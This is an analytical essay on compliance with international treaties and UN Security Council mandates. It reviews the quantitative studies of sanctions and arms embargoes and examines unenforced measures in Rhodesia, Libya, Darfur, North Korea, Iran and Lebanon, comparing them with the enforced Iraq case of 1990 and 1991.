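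Two other results cast some doubt on the idea that enforcement is what matters. In the Nautilus interview *Do international treaties work?*, Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues take this as a sign that treaties work by changing norms during the negotiations. It could equally mean that governments sign when they have already decided to change course. On either reading, much of the effect comes before any penalty could lawfully apply.

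The result on enforcement is still worth taking seriously because it agrees with the theory and the laboratory evidence, and because the estimates for complaint, oversight and transparency clauses are subject to many of the same biases but don't show the same benefit. However, it is not a reliable basis for predicting how much a penalty clause would improve a particular treaty.

Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because drafters dilute the text until everyone can accept it. Barrett reached a similar conclusion from theory.

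### Scoring obedience to the Security Council

States don't choose which Security Council resolutions bind them, so the Council's demands might offer cleaner evidence of compliance than treaties do. The International Peace Institute, a research organisation in New York, made the most ambitious attempt to collect this evidence. Its staff listed every demand that the Council made of warring parties in civil wars between 1989 and 2003, and found 1,531 demands in 367 resolutions on 25 wars.

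In *Understanding Compliance With UN Security Council Resolutions in Civil Wars*, Mikulaschek (2009) asked experts to score compliance with each demand as a whole number from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant that the parties had complied in none or almost none of the incidents that the demand covered, 2 in a minority, 3 in a majority, and 4 in all or almost all. For a demand with several parts, the experts considered which parts the parties had carried out and how much each mattered to the Council's aim.

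Mikulaschek made clear to the experts that the score measures compliance, not effectiveness. If a rebel army stopped fighting because it had run out of ammunition the day before the Council demanded a ceasefire, it would score a 4.

The experts also judged the depth of each demand, which Mikulaschek defined as how far it required a risky departure from the party's previous behaviour. That is easier to observe than a departure from what the party would otherwise have done, but the two can differ. The rebels without ammunition would be changing their behaviour greatly from the previous month, even though they were about to do so anyway.

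Several coding rules would affect any average calculated from the scores. All the parties that a demand addressed share one score, so the score doesn't distinguish a government that complied from a militia that didn't. A paragraph with several instructions usually counts as one demand, but a demand that the Council repeats in a new resolution counts as a new one. In 1995, for example, the Council told Liberia's factions in three resolutions to respect peacekeepers and aid workers, so the database records three demands.

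Counting repeated demands separately makes compliance look worse than it is. Suppose the Council makes ten different demands. The parties obey five at once, so the Council never mentions them again. They ignore the other five, which the Council issues four times each. The parties have obeyed half of what the Council wanted, but only five of the 25 recorded demands, or 20 percent. This is probably common, since the gap between resolutions and conduct is often widest where the Council keeps reaffirming its main demands, according to *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson, Executive Director, Security Council Report* (Thompson 2026). The database marks repetitions, so researchers could remove them.

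By 2010 the institute had extended its sample to 2006. Mikulaschek presented the results at an event recorded in the International Peace Institute's *A New Study on the UN Security Council and Civil Wars* (2010). In about 44 percent of the demands, the Council was backing an earlier agreement, asking warring parties only to do what they had already promised. These demands weren't necessarily easy ones, because a militia may promise to disarm without intending to.

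The Council made more than half of its demands while sanctions were in force against the parties concerned. Comparing these demands with the others in the database may not show whether sanctions help, because the Council tends to impose sanctions on the parties that defy it. The demands backed by sanctions would probably have a poor record even if sanctions worked.

The Council also chose which wars to address, adopting resolutions on 27 of 44 civil wars between 1989 and 2006. Parties in Africa and Europe received 88 percent of the demands, although Asia and the Americas had more than 40 percent of the wars. The countries the Council addressed tended to be more autocratic than those it did not. One reason Mikulaschek gave for these gaps is the veto, which permanent members can use to keep the Council out of their own territory and the places they care about most. The database therefore contains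 almost no evidence on whether great powers obey mandates.

Mikulaschek said in 2010 that the results on compliance would come later. He expected compliance to be lower in more complicated conflicts and higher when the UN as a whole was committed to what the Council asked. Neither he nor the institute appears to have published the results.

*Understanding Compliance with Security Council Demands* (Mikulaschek and Perry, 2012) describes a database that would help to answer current questions. Two experts scored compliance with each demand in both the short and the medium term. The database records whether each demand was mandatory or hortatory, which could show whether the legal dispute over "decides" and "calls upon" matters in practice. It also records how far the permanent members agreed with one another. Yet in June 2026 Thompson was still suggesting the link between Council unity and implementation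 as a good topic for future research.

### A Council seat as a reward

The economists Caro-Burnett and Weese used the institute's scores in *UN Security Council Elections as an Incentive for Compliance* (2023), which they describe as the first quantitative examination of compliance with Council resolutions. They ask why a state would obey a costly demand when the UN can do little to punish it, and they answer that other member states may reward compliance with a seat on the Council.

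The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members to two-year terms. Most of these elections have little or no competition, because countries within each regional group tend to take turns. Caro-Burnett and Weese found that countries facing greater demands were more likely to win a seat. They also found that countries received more demands when they had not served recently and were therefore due for a turn, and that countries complied before their election but less afterwards.

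The fall in compliance after the election suggests that the General Assembly wasn't simply choosing cooperative countries, since those should have gone on cooperating once they had their Security Council seats. Game theory has a simple explanation for the fall. A newly elected country is like a player in the last round of a public goods game, because the UN Charter doesn't allow a retiring member to stand for immediate re-election, so the country can't earn another seat soon by behaving well.

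Other explanations are possible. Governments might win election when they are unusually cooperative, perhaps just after a peace deal, and then return to their normal conduct. A seat might also protect its holder from criticism. Rwanda, one of the examples that Caro-Burnett and Weese discuss, won an uncontested election in 1993 and was on the Council when the genocide began the following April. Electoral incentives would be a strange explanation for the genocide. The broader pattern may still be real, but the sample includes only countries affected by civil war, and a seat cannot serve as a reward for a rebel group or a permanent member.

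Caro-Burnett and Weese also had to reconcile their result with a 2014 study by Erik Voeten, which found that countries cooperated more after joining the Council. Voeten measured cooperation by contributions to peacekeeping, which resolutions seldom require of a particular country. A new member might well send more troops abroad while doing less of what the Council asks of it at home.

### Resolutions that back a peace agreement

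Many of the Council's demands repeat promises, so one test is whether repeating them helps. In *Remaining Seized of the Matter*, Hauenstein and Joshi studied 34 comprehensive peace agreements that ended civil wars after 1989. They compared the language of the Council's resolutions with how much of each agreement the parties carried out. Parties implemented more of an agreement when a resolution named and shamed those breaking it, brought outside organisations into the process, or raised resources for it.

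A 2020 article on Good Authority, a political science website, reported how much of an agreement parties completed over ten years. They completed an average of 57 percent when the UN sent no peacekeepers and the UN Security Council passed no resolutions on the agreement, 78 percent with resolutions but no peacekeepers, and 68 percent with both.

Sending peacekeepers is associated with implementation that is ten percentage points lower, but this is much more likely to be because the UN sends them where an agreement is in most danger than because they reduce implementation. Selection may also explain part of the 21-point gain associated with resolutions. The Council may pass them where the great powers already support a settlement and are prepared to pay for it, and such a settlement would probably do better in any case. The 21-point gain is therefore best treated as a generous estimate of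 what resolutions achieve.

Besides urging compliance, a few of these resolutions threatened economic sanctions. Others raised money, which can matter as much to a government that wants to comply but can't afford to. In Resolution 818 (1993), the Security Council asked donors to help Mozambique's peace process promptly, and three months later a conference raised another $70 million. Chayes and Chayes would call this managing compliance, and it seems to have worked here.

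Beardsley (2013) found that the UN could succeed as a short-term peacemaker when it relied on diplomacy and sanctions, but struggled to improve the long-term prospects of peace unless peacekeepers followed. Condemnations had little effect on whether peace lasted. Timing may explain the contrast with Hauenstein and Joshi. Naming a government that has broken a signed agreement lets its critics hold it to the text, while condemning fighters in the middle of a war usually means asking them for concessions they never promised.

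Prevented wars are the hardest successes to count. *Resolving Civil Wars before They Start* (2015) addresses this problem by treating every dispute between 1960 and 2005 in which an ethnic group sought more control over its territory, from Scotland to Kashmir, as a potential civil war. Most of these disputes never turned violent. Diplomatic action by the UN Security Council that directly addressed the disputing parties made armed conflict less likely, while force and sanctions had a more indirect preventive effect.

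The case of Cyprus suggests that a resolution can help even if nobody enforces it. Its Greek Cypriot leaders had campaigned on a promise to install missiles, and in 1997 that plan threatened to set off a conflict with the Turkish side. The UN Security Council adopted several resolutions that deplored sophisticated new weapons on the island and encouraged mediation. These seem to have given the leaders political cover to back down, although other governments were also pressing them. Such cover helps only leaders who are already looking for a way out.

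### Targeted sanctions

When the UN Security Council does impose a consequence, it now usually aims sanctions at particular people, firms or goods rather than whole economies. The largest study of these measures comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a network of scholars and officials led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert. The consortium divided the UN's sanctions since the early 1990s into about sixty episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their purpose changed substantially.

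Each episode was judged against three possible aims. Sanctions may coerce a target into changing its conduct, constrain it by making the forbidden conduct harder, or signal that it has broken a norm. An episode counted as effective only if it ended well and the UN's sanctions had contributed to that outcome.

| Aim | Episodes judged effective |
|---|---|
| Coerce | About 10 percent |
| Constrain | Just over a quarter |
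| Signal | Just over a quarter |

Judging by these figures, continued sanctions are more likely to slow a violator down than to persuade it to comply. They can still be useful when the mandate forbids building a weapon, because a programme short of parts and money takes longer to finish. The freeze on Russia's reserves also makes sense as a way to slow Russia down.

The rates depend on expert judgement because the UN almost never uses sanctions alone. Mediators, peacekeepers or other governments' sanctions are usually at work at the same time, so experts have to decide how much of the result to credit to the UN sanctions. Sanctions meant as a signal are particularly hard to judge, since the target may understand the message and still not change its behaviour.

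The figures may also understate how well the threat of sanctions works. *Resolving Civil Wars before They Start* cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's finding that the most effective sanctions are those that governments threaten and never have to impose. Suppose the Council threatens 100 violators, and 60 give way. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, the most stubborn, and coerces 4 of them. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 10 percent, although the policy had worked in 64 of the 100 cases. Nobody knows the true proportions, because many threats are private and some violators give way before anyone threatens them.

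Thompson, whose organisation has followed the Council for more than twenty years, says that consistent enforcement of sanctions is missing, along with capacity and agreement on what the sanctions are for. She doesn't think ignorance is the main obstacle, since the Council's committees and panels of experts supply plenty of information about violations.

### Arms embargoes

An arms embargo is meant to stop suppliers from selling weapons to a state or armed group and to press that state or group to change its behaviour. It can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other.

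In 2007 researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Uppsala University examined arms flows and the targets' behaviour under 27 embargoes that the UN had imposed since 1990. Behaviour improved in only about a quarter of the cases. It improved considerably more often where UN peacekeepers were present, the opposite of the pattern in Hauenstein and Joshi's averages. Peacekeepers can watch ports and airfields, so they may make an embargo harder to evade. But a target that has agreed to let them in has usually already decided to cooperate to some extent.

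In a 2013 article, the American political scientist Jennifer Erickson examined whether arms suppliers obeyed embargoes. Using records of the trade in small arms and major weapons from 1981 to 2004, she found that embargoes on average reduced exports by the states that were supposed to observe them. Embargoes have a reputation for working less well than this, because exporters lose sales by complying and often face no penalty for cheating.

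*Stopping the legal flow of weapons* covers only the legal trade. A government that secretly flies rifles to a client doesn't report them as exports, so it may appear restrained in the data. An embargo might reduce recorded sales partly because some sales continue in secret. That seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, because tanks and aircraft are hard to hide, but it could explain a good part of the fall in rifle sales.

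Erickson's result and the 2007 study can both be right. If most suppliers obey, the others can charge more, and a small war doesn't need many rifles. Whether the target runs short then depends mostly on the least obedient supplier, so a negotiator can learn very little about it from the average exporter's conduct.

### Where the studies agree, and where they stop

Most of this research suggests that a mandate works better when someone follows it up with money, mediation, troops or penalties. Hauenstein and Joshi, Beardsley, and the researchers in Stockholm and Uppsala all found this in some form, although they disagree about which kind of follow-up helps. Holding parties to an agreement they have already made also seems easier than imposing one on them, and limiting what a violator can do seems easier than changing its mind.

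The studies conflict most sharply over monitoring and publicity. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight or transparency clauses, whereas Hauenstein and Joshi found that resolutions naming violators helped. These findings concern slightly different things, because a treaty clause only promises oversight, while a resolution names an actual offender at a particular moment. Neither result supports the view that information is enough when nobody is prepared to use it. Nor does the finding by Hoffman and colleagues mean that verification is useless, since a breach must be detected before it can be penalised.

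Better statistics could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could, for instance, publish the institute's compliance scores with the repeated demands removed and compare demands of similar depth. The datasets would still omit cases in which a government considers breaking a mandate but decides against it because the response would be too severe, so researchers are most likely to miss the most successful threats.

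The samples are also least informative about the agreements with the highest stakes. The Council's demands fell mainly on governments and armed groups in poorer countries at war, and the treaty studies average over many promises that required little of anyone. There are only a handful of cases in which rival great powers agreed to give up a weapon they both wanted, far too few for a statistical comparison.

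## Security Council measures that went unenforced

Credible enforcement requires five conditions: timely detection, attribution, an actor with the means, an actor with the will, and a penalty greater than the gain from cheating. Case histories can show which of these were missing when a mandate failed. The Security Council demanded substantial sacrifices over Rhodesia, Libya, Darfur, North Korea, Iran and Lebanon, and mostly did not get them. In 1991, however, a coalition went to war and enforced the Council's demand that Iraq leave Kuwait.

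### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1979

In November 1965 the government of Rhodesia, a British colony where about one person in twenty was white, declared independence to prevent rule by the black majority. Within days the Council called on all states not to recognise the new regime and to do their utmost to break off economic relations with it, including the supply of oil. Rhodesia had no coast and no oil of its own, and its crude came by pipeline from Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique.

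Britain was Rhodesia's legal sovereign and had a large navy, but it had ruled out an invasion. In April 1966, with tankers heading for Beira, the Security Council adopted Resolution 221. The resolution let only Britain use force, and only to stop ships that it reasonably believed were carrying oil to Beira for Rhodesia.

The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira until Mozambique became independent in 1975, and the pipeline stayed shut. But Rhodesia got refined fuel from South Africa and through Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), another Mozambican port, which Resolution 221 didn't cover. In 1978 an official inquiry led by the lawyer Thomas Bingham found that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had kept Rhodesia supplied, although the British state owned about half of BP. For some years from 1968 a French company made the deliveries for them in exchange for oil elsewhere, and Shell and BP told a British minister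 about the arrangement.

The Council made some of the sanctions against Rhodesia mandatory in December 1966 and extended them to nearly all trade in 1968. In 1971 the US Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which stopped the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States still bought the same material from a communist one. American companies were buying chrome from the Soviet Union, so the government had to let in Rhodesian chrome too. A federal appeals court accepted that this broke the country's obligations under the UN Charter, but held that Congress was free to break them. Congress repealed the amendment in 1977.

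Everybody knew roughly where Rhodesia's oil came from, and Britain and the United States had many ways to press the suppliers, but they lacked the will. Britain did not want a confrontation with South Africa, an important trading partner, and the US Congress did not want to depend on Soviet chrome.

South Africa could withhold more from Rhodesia than any other country could, but for ten years it refused to do so. In 1976 it decided it wanted a settlement and held back fuel, arms and railway traffic. That September the Rhodesian prime minister, Ian Smith, accepted majority rule in principle. A guerrilla war was also wearing his government down, so South African pressure was not the only cause. The parties reached a final settlement in December 1979, and Rhodesia became Zimbabwe the following year.

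### Libya since 2011

In February 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters, the Council unanimously ordered every UN member to stop supplying arms to Libya. Gaddafi fell that year, but the embargo remained and applied to both sides when the country later split between rival governments.

Any government could comply with the arms embargo on Libya by refusing to export weapons there. In 2016 the Council also let states inspect suspicious ships on the high seas off Libya if they first made a good-faith effort to get consent from the flag state, the country where the ship was registered. The European Union started a naval operation, Irini, in 2020 to carry out these inspections.

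In January 2020, the main outside powers in Libya's civil war met in Berlin and promised to respect the UN arms embargo. The UN mission in Libya reported new violations within days. In June, a Greek frigate tried to inspect the *Çirkin*, a Tanzanian-flagged cargo ship bound for Libya, but the Turkish warships escorting it refused to allow the inspection. In November, a German team boarded the *Roseline A*, a Turkish ship, but abandoned the search when Turkey objected.

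Turkey, which supported the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, complained that the naval operation Irini would mostly stop supplies to that government, because the rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, received his by air and overland. The criticism was reasonable, but the embargo still applied to Turkey.

In March 2021 the UN's panel of experts on Libya called the embargo "totally ineffective". The experts reported that states supporting the two sides were violating it extensively and openly. These states controlled the whole supply chain, which made shipments harder to intercept.

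Investigators had found many of the weapons and traced them to governments, and European navies had the ships to intercept some of the shipments. But stopping the *Çirkin* by force could have started a fight between two NATO members. The EU instead froze the assets of the Turkish company that operated the ship. For Turkey, this was a small loss compared with the benefit of its intervention, which had helped its ally break Haftar's siege of Tripoli.

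### Darfur since 2005

In 2004 the Council banned arms supplies to militias in Darfur, in western Sudan, and in 2005 it extended the ban to the government's forces there. Resolution 1591 (2005) also prohibited offensive military flights over the region and provided for travel bans and asset freezes.

The Security Council's arms embargo on Darfur requires each UN member to stop its own exports there. A committee of Council members can sanction individuals, and a panel of experts investigates for it, but the Council has not authorised anyone to intercept shipments by force. The embargo also covers only Darfur, so foreign governments may sell arms to the Sudanese army for use elsewhere in the country. Soldiers can then take those arms into Darfur.

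In April 2023 the army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that came to control most of Darfur. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025) states that the army bombed the region widely in 2024, in breach of the ban on military flights. The RSF used sophisticated weapons and dispersed supply lines to counter the army's advantage in the air. The panel also found reports of Colombian mercenaries in Darfur credible, and Colombia apologised to Sudan. Chad did not answer the panel's request to visit its side of the border.

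The panel gave this report to the sanctions committee in December 2024, and the committee, which had no chair, took it up in April 2025. At the renewal in September 2025, Britain complained that some Council members had held up the panel's work for months (UN, 2025). The sanctions on individuals, which the Council had introduced twenty years earlier, then applied to five people (L'Orient-Le Jour, *L'embargo de l'ONU sur les armes vers le Darfour prolongé d'un an*, 2025).

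A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council later found that people and companies linked to the United Arab Emirates had played a significant role in networks that recruited, paid and transported foreign fighters for the RSF. Africanews (2026) reported that the UAE regularly denies giving the group military support. The mission also said that foreign drones had strengthened the army, though it called its findings on the army's suppliers preliminary.

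On 24 August 2026 the United States proposed extending the embargo to the whole of Sudan and stating explicitly that it covered drones and their components. The draft would also have given the panel more experts. Massad Boulos, a senior adviser to President Trump, told the Council that more than twelve countries were giving the two sides military support, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. He added that many drones carried no markings, which made it hard to tell who had launched an attack.

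The existing sanctions were due to expire on 12 September, and the Council extended them for a month. La Nación's *UN extends partial Sudan arms embargo for a month while talks continue* describes the argument after the vote. The American delegate said that his country would not "rubber stamp another year" of the status quo. Russia, which supports the army, vowed to block any wider restrictions. Its delegate asked why the United States wanted a national embargo now that the army was winning, but had not wanted one in 2023, when the RSF was threatening the capital. China warned that Sudan might break up, and Sudan invoked its right to defend itself.

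Russia's question was self-interested but fair. An arms embargo does more harm to the side that relies more on open, legal purchases, which in Sudan is probably the army.

The National's *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur* (2026) reported that six of the fifteen Council members resisted widening the embargo beyond Darfur: China, Russia, Pakistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. That left nine, the minimum needed to pass a resolution if nobody vetoes it. *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December* (Boechat, 2026) reported that the United States withdrew its proposal for lack of support. On 8 October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2830, which kept the embargo limited to Darfur and extended it to 11 December. The panel's term runs a month longer. In late November members had still not agreed on widening the embargo, according to El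 Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث تدهور الأوضاع الإنسانية في السودان وتجديد نظام العقوبات*.

The same six countries abstained earlier in 2026 when the Council renewed its arms embargo on neighbouring South Sudan, and the nine remaining votes were enough to pass it (UN, 2026). Russia let that embargo pass although it disliked it, but in Sudan it had an ally to protect.

The United States' threat to reject another year of the old embargo was also weak, because carrying it out would have let even the ban on arms for Darfur lapse. Russia could accept that outcome more easily than the United States could.

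In Darfur, too, the main missing condition is the will to enforce the measures, and Russia is not the only reason. The United States has been seeking a truce together with Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the UN mission linked firms from one of these countries to the RSF's supplies. Sanctioning a friendly government is harder for Washington than sanctioning people and organisations in the two sides' procurement and recruitment networks. It has imposed its own sanctions on eight of the latter, according to a UN meeting record.

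The conditions of detection and attribution are only partly met. Investigators can find supply networks, but slowly, and because the embargo covers only Darfur, any supplier can claim that its weapons were for another part of Sudan. Ali and Diamond (2026) argue in *How to Better Enforce the Darfur Arms Embargo* that the Council should strengthen enforcement of the existing embargo rather than expand it. They have a point, since governments that ignore a regional ban may well ignore a national one, but a national ban would at least remove the suppliers' excuse.

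### North Korea after the expert panel

After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council demanded that it hold no more tests, launch no more ballistic missiles and give up its nuclear weapons. The Council tightened its sanctions over the next eleven years. By the end of 2017 it had banned most of the country's exports and limited its imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year.

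China could do the most to enforce the sanctions on North Korea, since it accounts for nearly all of the country's recorded trade. China and Russia had voted for every round of sanctions. For 14 years, a panel of experts that included members from both countries reported violations to the Council.

North Korea went on to hold five more nuclear tests and to develop missiles that can probably reach the United States. China enforced the sanctions fairly strictly in 2017 and 2018 and less strictly later. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions. Russia then began buying North Korean shells and missiles, which the sanctions forbid, for its war in Ukraine.

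On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel. Thirteen members voted to keep it, and China abstained. The panel had been investigating Russia's arms deals with North Korea, so the veto protected Russia. Russia said that the sanctions had become outdated and that the Council should set an end date for them.

The sanctions themselves remain in force because they have no expiry date. Russia would need a new resolution to lift them, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. The panel had to be renewed every year, so Russia could end it by vetoing one renewal. By choosing whether a measure expires, its drafters determine whether a veto can end it or keep it in force.

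In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea. The team operates outside the UN, so Russia can't veto it. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that Russian ships had carried as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 2024. It also said that Russia had supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of refined petroleum that year, at least twice the annual limit on supplies from all countries combined.

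The new team can probably publish more bluntly than the UN panel, whose Russian and Chinese experts had to accept its reports. But all eleven countries are American allies or close partners, so a government they accuse can dismiss their findings as propaganda more easily than it could dismiss findings that a Russian expert had signed.

The veto against the panel weakened detection and attribution less than it might have, because the team still identifies large violations and who committed them. Enforcement fails because the will to penalise North Korea is lacking and the penalties are too small. China does not want its neighbour to collapse, and Russia wants the ammunition. The North Korean leadership seems to regard nuclear weapons as a guarantee of its survival, so a large enough penalty would have to threaten the regime, and China would probably refuse to impose it.

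### Iran and the snapback

The Council first demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich within limits in exchange for relief from those sanctions. The negotiators faced the problem that Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so a threat to restore them would have little credibility.

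Resolution 2231 (2015) prevented Russia and China from using a veto to block the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Any country still in the nuclear deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

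Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before the procedure was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the UN account. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto. The sanctions and the demand to stop enrichment returned on 27 September.

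The snapback got past the veto, but a state can still dispute whether it was validly used. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly every other Council member held that it no longer had the right to do so. In 2025 the three European governments were still in the deal, and Britain argued that the resolution required only a notification. Russia replied that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and that their notification was therefore invalid.

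The snapback also applied only to the return of the sanctions, while everything needed to make them work remained under the usual rules. China and Russia could still keep the panel of experts from starting work and, on 17 September 2026, veto its renewal. Russia argued that the Council had already finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). To prevent this, a drafter would have to protect the panel in the same way as the sanctions, for instance by letting the Secretary-General appoint it and keeping it in place until the Council voted to end it.

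American and Israeli strikes made detection harder. Until June 2025, international inspectors still visited Iran's enrichment plants and measured its declared uranium, although Iran had restricted their work for years. The strikes that month damaged the plants, and Iran then suspended cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. In September Iran agreed on terms for wider inspections but abandoned them after the sanctions returned. A second campaign of strikes began on 28 February 2026. That September, inspectors had still not verified Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring sanctions on Iran* (2026).

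Whether or not the strikes were lawful, they set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, which sanctions had failed to stop. They also made it harder for other governments to tell what Iran still had. A country that fears another attack has a stronger reason to want a bomb and to hide its work on one, so the loss of inspections may matter more than the damaged plants.

In Iran's case, detection therefore failed because neither the panel nor the inspectors could do their work. Attribution failed in an unusual way, because permanent members disagree about whether the acts in question are forbidden. The United States and Israel had the means and the will to use force, but the states that could have withheld much from Iran, above all China, did not want to do so.

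The American delegate described the veto as part of a broader campaign against panels that might implicate Council members or their partners. She cited the end of the panels for Mali and North Korea and difficulties over those for Yemen and the Central African Republic, The National reported. Much of this is true, but Russia and China don't oppose every panel. In November 2026 the Council renewed the one on Yemen's Houthi militia without opposition, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*. It also unanimously renewed the panel on al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group, and let states inspect ships on the high seas that they reasonably suspect of supplying it, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). No permanent member supports al-Shabaab, and none was willing to use its veto on behalf of the Houthis.

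### Lebanon since 2006

Resolution 1701 ended a month-long war between Israel and Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed Lebanese militia and political party, in August 2006. The Council called for the disarmament of all armed groups in Lebanon. It also called for Israel to withdraw its troops and for only the Lebanese government and the UN peacekeeping force, UNIFIL, to have weapons between the Israeli border and the Litani river.

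The Lebanese government was responsible for disarming Hezbollah, and UNIFIL was to help it. The Council let the force grow to 15,000 troops and authorised it to take all necessary action, within its capabilities, to keep its area from being used for hostile activities. But UNIFIL worked alongside the Lebanese army and generally did not search private property without it. The army was weaker than Hezbollah, which had ministers in most Lebanese cabinets, and Lebanese leaders feared that trying to disarm it would restart the civil war of 1975 to 1990.

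Hezbollah rearmed, and common estimates put its arsenal at about 15,000 rockets before the 2006 war and well over 100,000 by 2023. In 2018 Israel exposed tunnels under the border, and UNIFIL confirmed that some crossed it but could do little more than report this. On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, Hezbollah began firing across the border. Israel invaded Lebanon the next year and killed most of Hezbollah's leaders.

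A ceasefire in November 2024 again required the Lebanese army to dismantle Hezbollah's positions in the south. A new Lebanese government promised to do so, but Israel accused it of breaking the promise. Hezbollah resumed its rocket attacks in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Israel then invaded Lebanon again. Under a later framework, Israel is to withdraw as the Lebanese army disarms Hezbollah, but progress has stalled, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026).

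The Council decided in August 2025 to end UNIFIL's mandate on 31 December 2026. About 7,500 soldiers remain in the force, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*, and they will leave during 2027. In November 2026 the Israeli army said it had found Hezbollah weapons between 100 and 250 metres from UN positions, according to Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal*. UNIFIL's spokesman said that any Israeli military presence north of the border line violates Resolution 1701. Israel and the United States oppose a new military force, and just over a month before the mandate's end there was no plan for what would follow UNIFIL, according to Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026).

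Libnanews' *UNIFIL* notes that Resolution 1701 will remain in force after the troops leave. The Council will still demand disarmament and an Israeli withdrawal, but there will be fewer people on the ground to report on either.

UNIFIL had neither the means nor the will to disarm Hezbollah. It would have had to fight a larger and better-armed enemy on its home ground, and the countries that contributed troops had not sent them for that. Israel had the means and eventually used them, but two invasions have not disarmed Hezbollah.

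### Iraq, 1990 and 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council demanded the same day that it withdraw immediately and unconditionally. Four days later the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, and it soon let navies enforce the ban at sea. On 29 November it adopted Resolution 678, by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. The resolution allowed states cooperating with Kuwait to use all necessary means to make Iraq withdraw if it had not done so by 15 January.

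The Council depended on states that were able and willing to act, and in 1990 there were enough of them. The United States sent more than 500,000 troops and led a coalition of over thirty countries. The coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, and by the end of February it had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

All five conditions were present to an unusual degree. An occupying army is easy to detect, and nobody could doubt that this one was Iraq's. The United States had the means to act, and its fear of Iraqi control of Gulf oil gave it the will. The Soviet Union, which might have vetoed the resolution a few years earlier, wanted good relations with Washington. The coalition also reduced the usual temptation to leave punishment to others, because allies, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the war cost the United States.

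Yet the threat failed to make Iraq withdraw, although it had nearly seven weeks to do so after Resolution 678. Before the invasion, Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle, according to the transcript that Iraq published. He may have thought that the coalition would not attack, or that it would give up when it began to lose soldiers. A threat of enforcement can deter only if the violator believes it, and Saddam may have doubted this one even though it was the best supported in the Council's history.

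The trade ban on Iraq also influenced later disputes. It had no end date, so the United States and Britain could keep it in place despite growing protests about the suffering of Iraqi civilians, and most of it lasted until 2003. David Caron, an American law professor, called this power a "reverse veto". Other Council members grew wary of open-ended sanctions, and the Council has since put expiry dates on many of them. Expiry dates favour states that want the sanctions to end, as the United States found over Sudan.

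### What failures can prove

Six cases chosen because they failed can't show how often the Council fails or, on their own, that a missing condition caused the failures. Suppose the Council makes 100 costly demands, of which states obey 40 and defy 60. Suppose also that no capable state is willing to enforce 36 of the obeyed demands and 54 of the defied ones. Will is then missing in 90 percent of both groups, so its absence doesn't explain why some demands fail and others succeed. Anyone who studied only the 60 failures would see that will was missing in 54 of them and conclude that its absence caused the failures.

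Iraq is only one comparison, and it differed from the other cases in many ways besides the will to enforce. It had annexed an entire UN member state in a region that rich countries depended on for oil, just as the Cold War was ending.

Blaming a failure on a lack of will is circular if the only evidence is that nobody acted. The explanation is more convincing when the evidence is independent of the result. For example, Russia announced before the October vote on Sudan that it would block a wider embargo, Turkish warships openly defended the *Çirkin*, and the US Congress wrote its exception for chrome into law. The explanation is less certain for Lebanon, where the UN's weakness and its caution are hard to tell apart.

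Failures are better evidence that something is not sufficient. Over Libya, investigators identified many of the violators and the violations continued, so good detection and attribution are not enough. Britain had legal authority to use force off Beira and exercised it for nine years without stopping the oil, so authority that covers only one route is not enough either. The snapback shows that removing a veto at one stage does little if a state can still veto at the next.

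### What unenforced measures still achieved

States complied almost perfectly with the Council's call not to recognise Rhodesia, but poorly with its embargoes on oil and chrome. Not even South Africa, which kept Rhodesia supplied with fuel, ever formally recognised it. Governments gave up almost nothing by withholding recognition, whereas some would have lost a good deal by withholding oil or doing without chrome.

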